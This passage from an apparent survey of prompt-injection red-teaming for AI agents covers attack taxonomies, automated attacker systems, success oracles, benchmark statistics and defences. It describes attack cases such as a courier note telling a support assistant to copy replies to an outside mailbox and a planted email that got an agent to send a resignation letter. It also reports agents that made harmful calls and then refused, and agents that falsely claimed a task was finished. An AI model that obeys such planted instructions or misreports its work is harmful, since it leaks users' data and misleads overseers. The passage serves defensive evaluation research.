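The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. One attack can combine several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that half of the templates they labelled from public benchmarks used three or fewer. AgentDojo's templates covered only four of the six classes, so a good score on AgentDojo is not evidence that a system can resist attacks from the other two.

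#### AutoPI

AutoPI, which the same two researchers presented in November 2026, uses PIAtlas to guide a search. For each task, a model writes one attack for every specific form on the list. If an attack fails, a second model explains why, and the first model tries up to three more versions of the same form. AutoPI reports two measures:

attack success rate = tasks broken at least once / all tasks

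technique coverage = techniques that worked at least once / 34

The table compares AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner is the three-agent system with a strategy library. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo uses a model to improve attack texts and doesn't support the office tasks, which are the hardest. The success rates come from runs with similar computing budgets, except that AutoDojo's was about three times as large. The technique counts come from longer runs.

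| Attacker | All tasks broken (%) | Tasks broken without the office tasks (%) | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every form | 42.9 | 73.6 | 31 |
| AutoPI, reworking one standard attack | 68.2 | 86.9 | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1 | 96.9 | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 81.7 | 22 |
| AutoDojo | – | 62.2 | 21 |

The two AutoPI rows show the trade-off most clearly because both come from the same models. Reworking a good attack broke more tasks, while trying every form found more ways to break them. Over 99 per cent of the successful attacks from Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority, so an owner who repaired only the weaknesses it found could miss many others.

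AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its attacks from the same list used to measure their variety. When Damianakis and Psounis limited every attacker to 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4). They also compared the attack texts using two measures of similarity that don't rely on the list. Across all the tasks, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's by one measure and more varied by the other. AutoPI led on both only after the researchers removed the tasks that the standard attack could break. Its lead in variety is probably real, but smaller than 31 to 22.

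Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant target, AutoPI broke six of 97 tasks and its two trained rivals broke five each. The paper's summary gives AutoPI's advantage as 20 to 50 per cent, which is one or two tasks. The other 91 tasks remained unbroken after up to 529 attempts each, so Schulhoff's claim that automated tools always find thousands of working prompts is too strong, at least for a fixed set of tasks and a limited number of attempts.

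Only nine techniques worked against Haiku. Low coverage can mean that the target is strong or that the attacker tried too little, so a report should also list the techniques that failed. Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is untested whether those attacks would produce a better defence than PIMiner's.

### Variety in the tools an attack uses

PIAtlas does not count an attack as new just because it takes a new path. If the courier's note and a help page contain the same text, they count as one technique, even though the shop may have to protect the note and the page separately. Two other systems search for variety in what the agent does with its tools.

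*T-MAP* (2026) keeps a grid of eight kinds of harm by eight styles of attack. Each of the 64 cells holds the best prompt found for that combination. For a weak cell, a model adapts a successful prompt from another cell. It also uses a graph of tool calls, which records how often each step from one tool to the next succeeded or failed, and why. If attempts to go from a file search to an email keep failing because the file path is wrong, the next prompt can take another route.

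T-MAP ran 300 prompts against GPT-5-mini in each of five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. On average, 57.8 per cent of the cells ended with an attack that a judge model rated as fully achieving its goal. The best rival method, which changed successful prompts without studying the tool calls, reached 32.5 per cent. T-MAP's successful attacks used 21.8 different sequences of tool calls per environment, compared with 12.8 for the rival.

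Much of that increase comes from T-MAP's higher success rate, which corresponds to about 37 successful attacks, compared with 21 for the rival. Each method had roughly six distinct sequences for every ten successes. Matching the rival's ratio with more successes is still an achievement, because repeats usually become more common as successes accumulate. But different sequences can exploit the same flaw. If the support assistant looks up an order twice instead of once before leaking the address, the sequence is different but the same repair would work. The user is also the attacker in T-MAP's tests, so some of its successes may not cross a security boundary.

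*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates varied test cases before the attack begins. Given an agent's tools, a model first lists specific harms, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes several test cases for each harm, and is given the earlier ones so that each new case can use different tool calls or different hostile content. The harmful request may come from the user or from something the agent reads. This method produced about 2.5 times as many different harms and twice as many different sequences of tool calls as simpler ways of generating tests.

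An attacker model then reworks each case to make it more persuasive. Its training rewards it for succeeding and for keeping the original harm and sequence of tools, which should stop it from turning every test into its most successful attack. The researchers trained an attacker with 8 billion parameters on successful examples from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The training more than doubled the small model's success rate and raised it above DeepSeek-R1's. The target agents ran on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and o4-mini. The coverage figures describe the planned tests and don't show that attacks succeeded along all those paths.

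### Discoveries outside the list

All these systems reward variety within categories that someone has defined. ASPIRE's count of distinct combinations is broader than a count of techniques, but it still covers only the kinds of difference its designers chose. A system can also leave its list of techniques open, as Google DeepMind seems to have done for Gemini 4. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind's automated red team earns rewards for new techniques, but that the company hasn't published the categories or its coverage. An open list makes it possible to reward techniques nobody anticipated, but outsiders can't use it to compare two attackers, and a model that judges novelty may classify a renamed technique as new.

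PIAtlas has rules for growing. Damianakis and Psounis would add a class only if it meets four conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. No existing class can include it as a technique without changing how it works.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
4. It calls for a different kind of defence.

By these rules, several supposedly new attacks are not new. Poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memories, for example, are familiar kinds of text that arrive by a new route. The researchers also examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. However, they placed 709 of those categories outside the classification, as matters of delivery, purpose or something else it doesn't cover, which weakens this evidence.

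The labelling procedure makes an unknown mechanism harder to notice, because an attack that fits none of the other five classes receives the label for a plain instruction, which already applies to 99 per cent of the benchmark templates. A separate label for attacks that work for unexplained reasons would help, since people could examine those cases first. The third condition is sensible for a shared reference work, but a search that followed it strictly could never earn a reward for being first.

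Indirect prompt injection was an important discovery in 2023 because it meant a stranger could attack a user without talking to the assistant. PIAtlas classifies it only as a change in how an attack is delivered, so a search rewarded solely for new PIAtlas techniques would have received no reward for finding it.

#### Evidence of an unknown class

An attack can be new to a tool, a vendor or everyone, and only the last would mean that agents had found a class of flaw people didn't know. The agents' models were trained on much of the security literature, so an idea that looks original may come from that training. To make a convincing claim, testers would need to search papers, bug reports and forums from before the test. They would also need a record of what the agents' prompts and stored notes contained, because people often supply the idea. The designers of AgentDoS, for example, had already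 decided to look for agents that never release stored data.

A claim that agents have found a new attack vector would need an explanation that makes predictions. If the agents have found the real cause, removing it should stop the attack, while other changes should not. An independent team should be able to find the same weakness in unrelated software, which would show that it isn't peculiar to one program. Known fixes should also fail even when engineers apply them correctly. If an ownership check or a restriction on recipients stops the attack, the agents have found another case of a known flaw.

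The discoveries described so far don't meet this standard. The two largest families of explanations from Agent Hacks Agents were unproven claims of authority and harm split across innocent-looking steps, and security engineers already knew about both. ASPIRE's attack that registered an outsider's access key on GitHub was a good find, but attackers have long added keys to keep their access to a system. Agents have found many previously unknown flaws and unexpected paths. These findings are valuable to the owners who have to repair the flaws, but they aren't evidence of a new class of attack.

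## What counts as a successful attack, and how success is measured

To count successful attacks, new or repeated, a tester needs an oracle to determine which attacks worked. Suppose the courier's note on order 1042 contains an instruction for the support assistant to copy its reply to `[OUTSIDE MAILBOX]`. The attack can get as far as any of four stages.

| Stage | In the support assistant | Where a tester can look |
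|---|---|---|
| The model reads the injected text | `query_orders` returns the note | The prompt |
| The model changes its plan | It decides to add a recipient | Its written reasoning, if any, and its next steps |
| The model makes the call | It requests `send_reply` with the outside mailbox | The arguments in the trace |
| The harm occurs | A stranger receives the customer's address | The test shop's mail log |

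The change of plan is the hardest stage to observe, because a model doesn't always write down why it chose a call. The last two stages differ when the system blocks a call. If the shop's mail server rejects the outside mailbox, no address leaks, but the model still followed a stranger's instruction, and the same attack could leak addresses through a less strict mail server.

The success rate for the same runs can depend on whether a test counts the agent's calls or the harm they cause. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores AgentDojo runs with a strict rule, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed one, which also counts failed attempts. Under AgentDojo's default instructions, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of zero. This didn't prove that the model had resisted them, because the traces showed that it had often put off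 vague financial actions. The researchers therefore told the agent to act without asking for clarification.

A test can't measure a model's resistance to an attack if the model never reads the injected text. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose harness planted the attack only when a description field matched one of four exact phrases. In 39 of 43 attacks the field didn't match, but the harness ran the tests anyway and counted them as attacks. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8 per cent against one small open model. With the delivery and scoring corrected, that model read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

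Judging an attack by the agent's final message can also give the wrong result. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) reports that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out harmful calls and then refused the request. An oracle that checked only the final message would record these runs as safe.

### Three kinds of oracle

An oracle can inspect the environment, apply rules to the trace, or use a language model as a judge.

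When an attack's harm changes the test environment, that change is the strongest evidence that the attack succeeded. After the run, a program checks whether, for example, a message reached an outside mailbox or money left an account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such checks in its benchmark because an injection that hijacks an agent might also hijack a model that judges the agent. However, someone has to write a check for every attacker goal, and the check can detect only what the environment records. If the sandbox doesn't log web requests, the check will miss a person's address leaked through one.

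Rules over traces are easy to apply, but small differences between them can change the result greatly. Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs with two rules. The success rate was 21.7 per cent (56 runs) when the rule counted any use of the attacker's target tool, and 1.2 per cent (three runs) when it also checked the arguments. The looser rule counts harmless runs as successes whenever the user's own task needs the same tool. For example, it would count every reply the support assistant sends, because they all use `send_reply`. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a related fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, because it counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, although several of those tools do nothing harmful.

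Searching responses for telltale words is an even less reliable way to measure success. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

Some harms, such as a misleading summary, depend on meaning, so no simple rule can detect them. Testers use a model to judge these cases, and most published checks suggest that such judges are reliable. In *SynChain* (2026), reviewers who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96 of 100 traces. Zhou and colleagues found 94 per cent agreement on 100 tests of agents running on GPT-5-mini. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, reports an average F1 score of 89 per cent on 140 logs. (F1 combines missed successes and false alarms.) The score was 100 per cent for prompt injection but only 75 per cent for attacks in which agents contradict one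 another.

Averages like these don't show which way a judge errs. All four of the *SynChain* judge's errors counted failed attacks as successes. The researchers report a significance test with p = 0.125 as no evidence of systematic disagreement. But with only four disagreements, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, so it couldn't have detected a bias.

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) compared their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with another model, GPT-5.4, instead of with people. The two models agreed on 92 per cent of 178 attempts. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 classified the attempt as harmful and Haiku did not. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can make the same mistake.

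Model judges do worse when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied such cases in ordinary work, with no attacker. The judges often missed the failure, apparently because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message instead of checking what had changed. In an attack test, such a judge could accept an agent's report that it sent the copy when no message left the shop.

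A judge's errors do more damage if the judge also guides the attacker. *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that a wrong verdict in the middle of a conversation changes the attacker's later messages. Correcting the final verdicts can't show what a better-guided attacker would have found.

### How judge errors change the rate

If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

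measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge accepts as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it accepts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In its example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. But its TPR and FPR are 90 and 30 per cent on one system and 76 and 16 per cent on the other, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

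False positives matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* estimates that the pattern-matching scorers that come with most red-teaming tools have a true positive rate of about 90 per cent and a false positive rate of about 30 per cent. Suppose such a scorer assesses 1,000 attacks, of which 50 really succeeded. It counts 45 of those as successes, along with 285 of the 950 failures. The measured success rate is then 33 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent, and only 14 per cent of the recorded successes are real.

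If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be rearranged to estimate α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate, though. If the measured rate is 33 per cent, lowering the false positive rate from 30 to 28 per cent raises the estimate from 5 to 8 per cent. When there are few successes, it's safer for a person to check every one.

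### Defining the attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) needs a unit. Let a tester run *N* scenarios, each a user task paired with an attacker goal, and make *K* attempts at each. Let *Y*ᵢₖ be 1 if the oracle records a success on attempt *k* at scenario *i*, and 0 otherwise. Two common definitions are

ASR per attempt = (1/*NK*) Σᵢ Σₖ *Y*ᵢₖ

ASR per scenario = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₖ *Y*ᵢₖ.

The per-scenario rate counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds, so allowing more attempts can raise this rate but never lower it. A tester can also measure the share of user tasks on which at least one attack succeeds. The current AgentDojo has 949 scenarios built from 97 user tasks. Ten successes, each on a different task, would break about 1 per cent of its scenarios but about 10 per cent of its tasks.

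A report should also state the attempt budget, the threat model and the attacker's access alongside the attack success rate (ASR). An invented example of a complete result for the shop is: "An attacker who could write courier notes and read the assistant's replies had 20 attempts at each of 50 scenarios. In 12 scenarios, the mail log showed a customer's address going to a stranger." Reporting only "24 per cent ASR" would leave out most of what the owner needs.

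Giving the attacker more access can make a test much harsher than real conditions. In their tests of AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis gave the attacker the user's current request, the agent's tool calls and the results of those calls. They call this setup deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows so much and risks detection with every failure. The setup is a sensible way to look for remaining weaknesses, but the resulting success rate doesn't estimate how often real attacks would work.

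### Repeated attempts and zero results

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. One tester could therefore correctly report 5 per cent and another 64 per cent for the same target.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 5 per cent could mean that one scenario in 20 always breaks and the rest never do, in which case 20 attempts at each would still break only 5 per cent of scenarios. Attempts in a single conversation also affect one another, as in the TicketOracle tests. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than the 64 per cent expected from 20 independent attempts.

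Chouldechova and colleagues tested how differences in the chance of success across requests affect measured success rates on two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest levels of randomness, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

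Dingeto and Leeney tried to separate the effect of retrying from the effect of adapting. Retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and letting the attacker adapt raised it by another 8.3 points. With 96 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the gain from adapting runs from −4 to +21 points, so adapting may have added nothing.

Zero successes in 100 independent trials are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any true success rate up to about 3 per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no success in 100 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. For *n* trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. At a rate of 3 per cent, 1,000 hostile tickets would cause about 30 leaks. If the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, and each scenario either always breaks or never does, the tester has only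 ten independent results and the limit is 26 per cent.

Defences are also hard to compare with small tests. Shaw calculates that a tester needs 62 attack scenarios per defence for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 60 to 35 per cent. The suite had 43, so Shaw doesn't treat the lack of a significant difference between defences on GPT-5.6 Terra as proof that the defences had no effect.

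### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs, is the most common benchmark in this field. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. In a banking scenario, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send money to another account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it, runs the agent, and then checks the accounts to see whether the attacker's transfer was made.

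The 2024 version of AgentDojo had 629 scenarios. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and all the added scenarios are office tasks. Some came from *agentdojo inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalogue, which added attacks that steal data in bulk.

AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate (ASR). All three matter because a weak agent can look secure. In AgentDojo's tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one way to check for this, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete it even then,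 its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

The benchmark's standard attacks have become too easy to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a model between the tools and the agent to remove anything that looked like an injected instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent, ASR fell from 57.7 per cent to zero, while the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 83.0 to 74.1 per cent. They conclude that the attacks are weak and that a simple defence can saturate the benchmark, and they don't claim to have solved prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of all five benchmarks it covers, which use template attacks not written for the particular task.

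### AgentDyn and AgentRedBench

AgentDojo's user tasks also make some defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. A defence can therefore score well by fixing the plan at the start and ignoring every later instruction. Real work often includes legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first.

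AgentDyn combines 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life with attacker goals to make 560 scenarios. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows selected results for GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
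|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard 2, which discards suspicious results | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Tool filter, which chooses the tools in advance | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| DRIFT, which checks changes to an initial plan | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

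CaMeL stopped every attack, but its agent never completed a task. The tool filter reduced task completion only slightly in VeriGrey's tests on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it blocked tools the agent needed only later in the task.

Li and colleagues used one standard attack text and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of defences than about how much protection they give. Even so, attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo.

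AgentRedBench, from the company StackOne, covers more kinds of business software, with 215 scenarios in simulated versions of 24 services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. An attacker model writes new text for each run and has up to five attempts. The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. For example, the user asks the agent to email a summary to an account's owner but doesn't give the owner's address, and a planted note in the account supplies a wrong address.

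Across eight models, attack success rates ranged from 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney kept only those of their 1,731 candidate scenarios in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge that this makes the absolute rates an upper bound, and rely on the models' ranking instead. But the selection also affects the ranking, because it favours attacks that work on Haiku. The 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet therefore can't isolate the effect of safety training, although they suggest it does.

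They also count partial successes. In a related test on scenarios where attacks had already worked, counting partial successes raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 61.7 to 85.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, and by less than five percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. One passage in the paper excludes runs in which the attacker failed to produce a usable injection, but another counts them as failed attacks.

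### DTap and its red-teaming agent

The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap), from May 2026, imitates more than 50 services in 14 areas of work, including finance, medicine and coding. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks: 2,806 are harmless, 1,998 hide an attack in outside content, tools or skills, and in 1,878 the user is the attacker. For each attack task, its own program checks the environment for the harm.

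The attacks come from DTap-Red, an agent that receives a harmful goal and the program that checks for it. It works in a loop:

1. It looks up earlier successes and failures on similar goals.
2. It chooses from a library of attack methods and decides where to put the text: the user's prompt, a tool description, a skill, outside content or a combination.
3. It runs the target agent, and the program checks whether the harm occurred.
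4. If the attack failed, a model reads the trace and reports why. If the agent never read the text, DTap-Red can move it, and if the agent rejected the text, DTap-Red can rewrite it.

The loop runs up to ten times for each goal. For the benchmark, the target was a stand-in agent, such as OpenAI's agent framework with GPT-5.1. Experts selected good attacks from those that succeeded, and the researchers replayed them unchanged against other agents and reported the results as percentages.

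| Framework | Model | ASR, hidden attack | ASR, user attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7 | 58.8 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5 | 46.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 80.8 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 | 47.9 | 87.0 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7 | 28.9 | 86.3 |
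| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7 | 59.6 | 83.3 |

When the researchers stated the harmful goals openly, almost every agent refused, so the attacks clearly made a difference. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both threat models, but its table shows that OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against hidden attacks. GPT-OSS-120B's fairly low rate for hidden attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because it completed only 36 per cent of harmless tasks.

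Chen and colleagues argue that the harness has a large effect on security. With GPT-5.2, moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered ASR for hidden attacks from 46.7 to 35.6 per cent. The harness probably does matter, but some attacks may have failed on OpenClaw only because DTap-Red had developed them against OpenAI's framework. Running DTap-Red separately against each agent would help show how much of the difference comes from the harness.

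### Why rates from different studies rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each study measures its quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. Its own method's result came from the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the rival's came from a single answer. If each answer independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98 per cent of the time.

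Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each request without any jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison, which used a different judge, had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model. Of ten supposedly harmful political requests in that comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of the policy in question.

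For agents, even moving the attack text can reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate (ASR). In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, putting identical attack text either in a tool's result or in its description. Gemini 3 Flash's ASR was 8.8 per cent with the text in the result and 74.6 per cent with it in the description, while GPT-4.1's was 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so in this test a model's rank on one kind of attack was a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

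For most models, however, testing only tool results didn't hide a large weakness. It underestimated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 points. The average was 9.1 points because a few models account for most of the difference.

Success rates can depend as much on the attacker as on position. Damianakis and Psounis report on twelve defences, most of which were originally said to keep success rates near zero against fixed attacks. Once the attackers adapted, more than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve.

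Despite these limits, ASR can be used to compare two versions of the support assistant fairly if both face the same attacker, scenarios, budget and oracle, and the oracle is equally accurate on both. An owner who only wants to know whether a flaw exists doesn't need a rate, because one confirmed success is enough to show that it does.

### What to report besides ASR

A useful report would include seven other measures.

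| Measure | How to work it out | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of tools, entry points, paths and harms that the tests exercised | Tests covered tickets and courier notes but not tool descriptions |
| False alarms | Reported flaws that a person can't confirm, divided by all reported flaws | A "leak" turns out to be the customer's own address |
| Recall on planted flaws | Planted flaws found, divided by planted flaws | The tool finds a missing ownership check that engineers put in a test copy |
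| Normal task performance | Harmless tasks completed, with and without the defence | Customers can still find out where their parcels are |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | Model fees, computing and staff time, divided by distinct confirmed flaws | 1,000 versions of the courier's note count once |
| Repeatability | Share of reruns from a clean state in which a finding recurs | The address leaks in seven of ten reruns |
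| Performance on held-out targets | Results on software and models not used to tune the testing tool | The tool also works on another shop's assistant |

Testing specific attack techniques can reveal a weakness that a general search misses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique throughout, the model withstood the attempts in only 36 per cent of scenarios.

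Defences also produce false alarms that block harmless work. In Shaw's tests on GPT-5.6 Terra, having a model review every tool call didn't improve security, and 11.5 per cent of harmless tasks failed. The benchmark that Shaw audited had recorded many false rejections even when there was no defence to reject anything. The test environment lacked files that the tasks needed, and the harness counted the resulting errors as rejections by the defence. Running the harmless tasks without a defence exposes this kind of mistake.

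Planting flaws is the most direct way to test whether a search misses any, because the tester knows how many were planted. But engineers tend to plant flaws they already know about, so good recall on those doesn't guarantee good recall on unfamiliar ones.

Measurements of computing time should include preparation. When Damianakis and Psounis counted training, AutoPI used 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rivals. A software owner would still need to know how many attempts each tool makes per confirmed flaw.

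To make findings repeatable, Shaw's harness saves the software versions, the starting environment, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the rule used to judge success. Anyone can then rescore the run under a different rule. The audited benchmark had kept only percentages, so nobody could have found its errors from the published results.

Results on held-out targets show whether a tool or defence generalises. Dingeto and Leeney trained a classifier to detect injections in tool results and tested it on four services left out of its training. It caught 99.2 per cent of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7 per cent. Detection fell to 85.5 per cent on injections written by GPT-5.4 mini, which had written none of the training attacks. Commercial red-teaming services need the same kind of test, and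 *GreyZone* (2026) offers a common set of realistic applications for comparing them.

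## Tests of products in use by companies, competitions and governments

Model developers also run attacker agents against their own products. One successful attack can lead to a change that reaches every user. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described such a programme. Public competitions add human attackers, and government institutes in the US and Britain have helped design these competitions and analyse the results.

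### OpenAI's trained attackers

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker that tests it, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the planted text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so its attacker has more information to learn from than an outside attacker would.

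In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company says the attacker found strategies that its human red team and outside reports had missed. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so it's unclear how much safer the browser became.

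*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker from OpenAI, which trains alongside a varied group of defender models. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and a place to plant text, such as one tool result. It tries drafts on a defender and submits one. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Attacks that change something a real outsider couldn't reach earn nothing.

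Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model and on an AI-run vending machine, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 their most resistant model so far, but say that the problem is far from solved. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to measure progress. A model trained against one attacker may learn that attacker's usual methods, so tests by unrelated attackers are better evidence of its resistance.

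### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind (2025) automated its search for injection attacks on Gemini because searching by hand was slow. The attack methods in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* use different feedback. One adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make a successful attack more probable, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Another uses only Gemini's text output, which is all an outsider would see.

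Google used the results to strengthen later versions of Gemini. SecurityBrief US quotes Google DeepMind as saying that this testing helped to significantly improve Gemini's resistance during tool use and made Gemini 2.5 its most secure model. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of 13 models in a public competition. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's claim, which compares Gemini 2.5 only with its own models.

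#### A swarm of attackers

In November 2026 the company published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a coordinated swarm of eight two-agent teams. Each team began with a different strategy. The agents shared notes and could see the best attacks so far, with their scores. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, so the swarm had at most 320.

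The attacker's goals in the 100 test scenarios are harmless. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the planted text instructs the agent to record blood-pressure readings. This measures whether a model follows a stranger's instructions when the action doesn't look dangerous. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
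|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

A tester who used only Gemini 3.8 Flash would have found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, while a stronger attacker succeeded in 13 with the same number of attempts.

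Even the last column may understate what the swarm can do, because the agents in those runs worked from a fixed collection of strategies. When agents running on Gemini 4 Argon started with no strategies but saved new ones as they went, they broke 95 per cent of the Gemini 3.8 Flash scenarios within 150 attempts, compared with 66 per cent with the fixed collection. Kurakin and colleagues didn't report results for this arrangement against Gemini 4 Argon.

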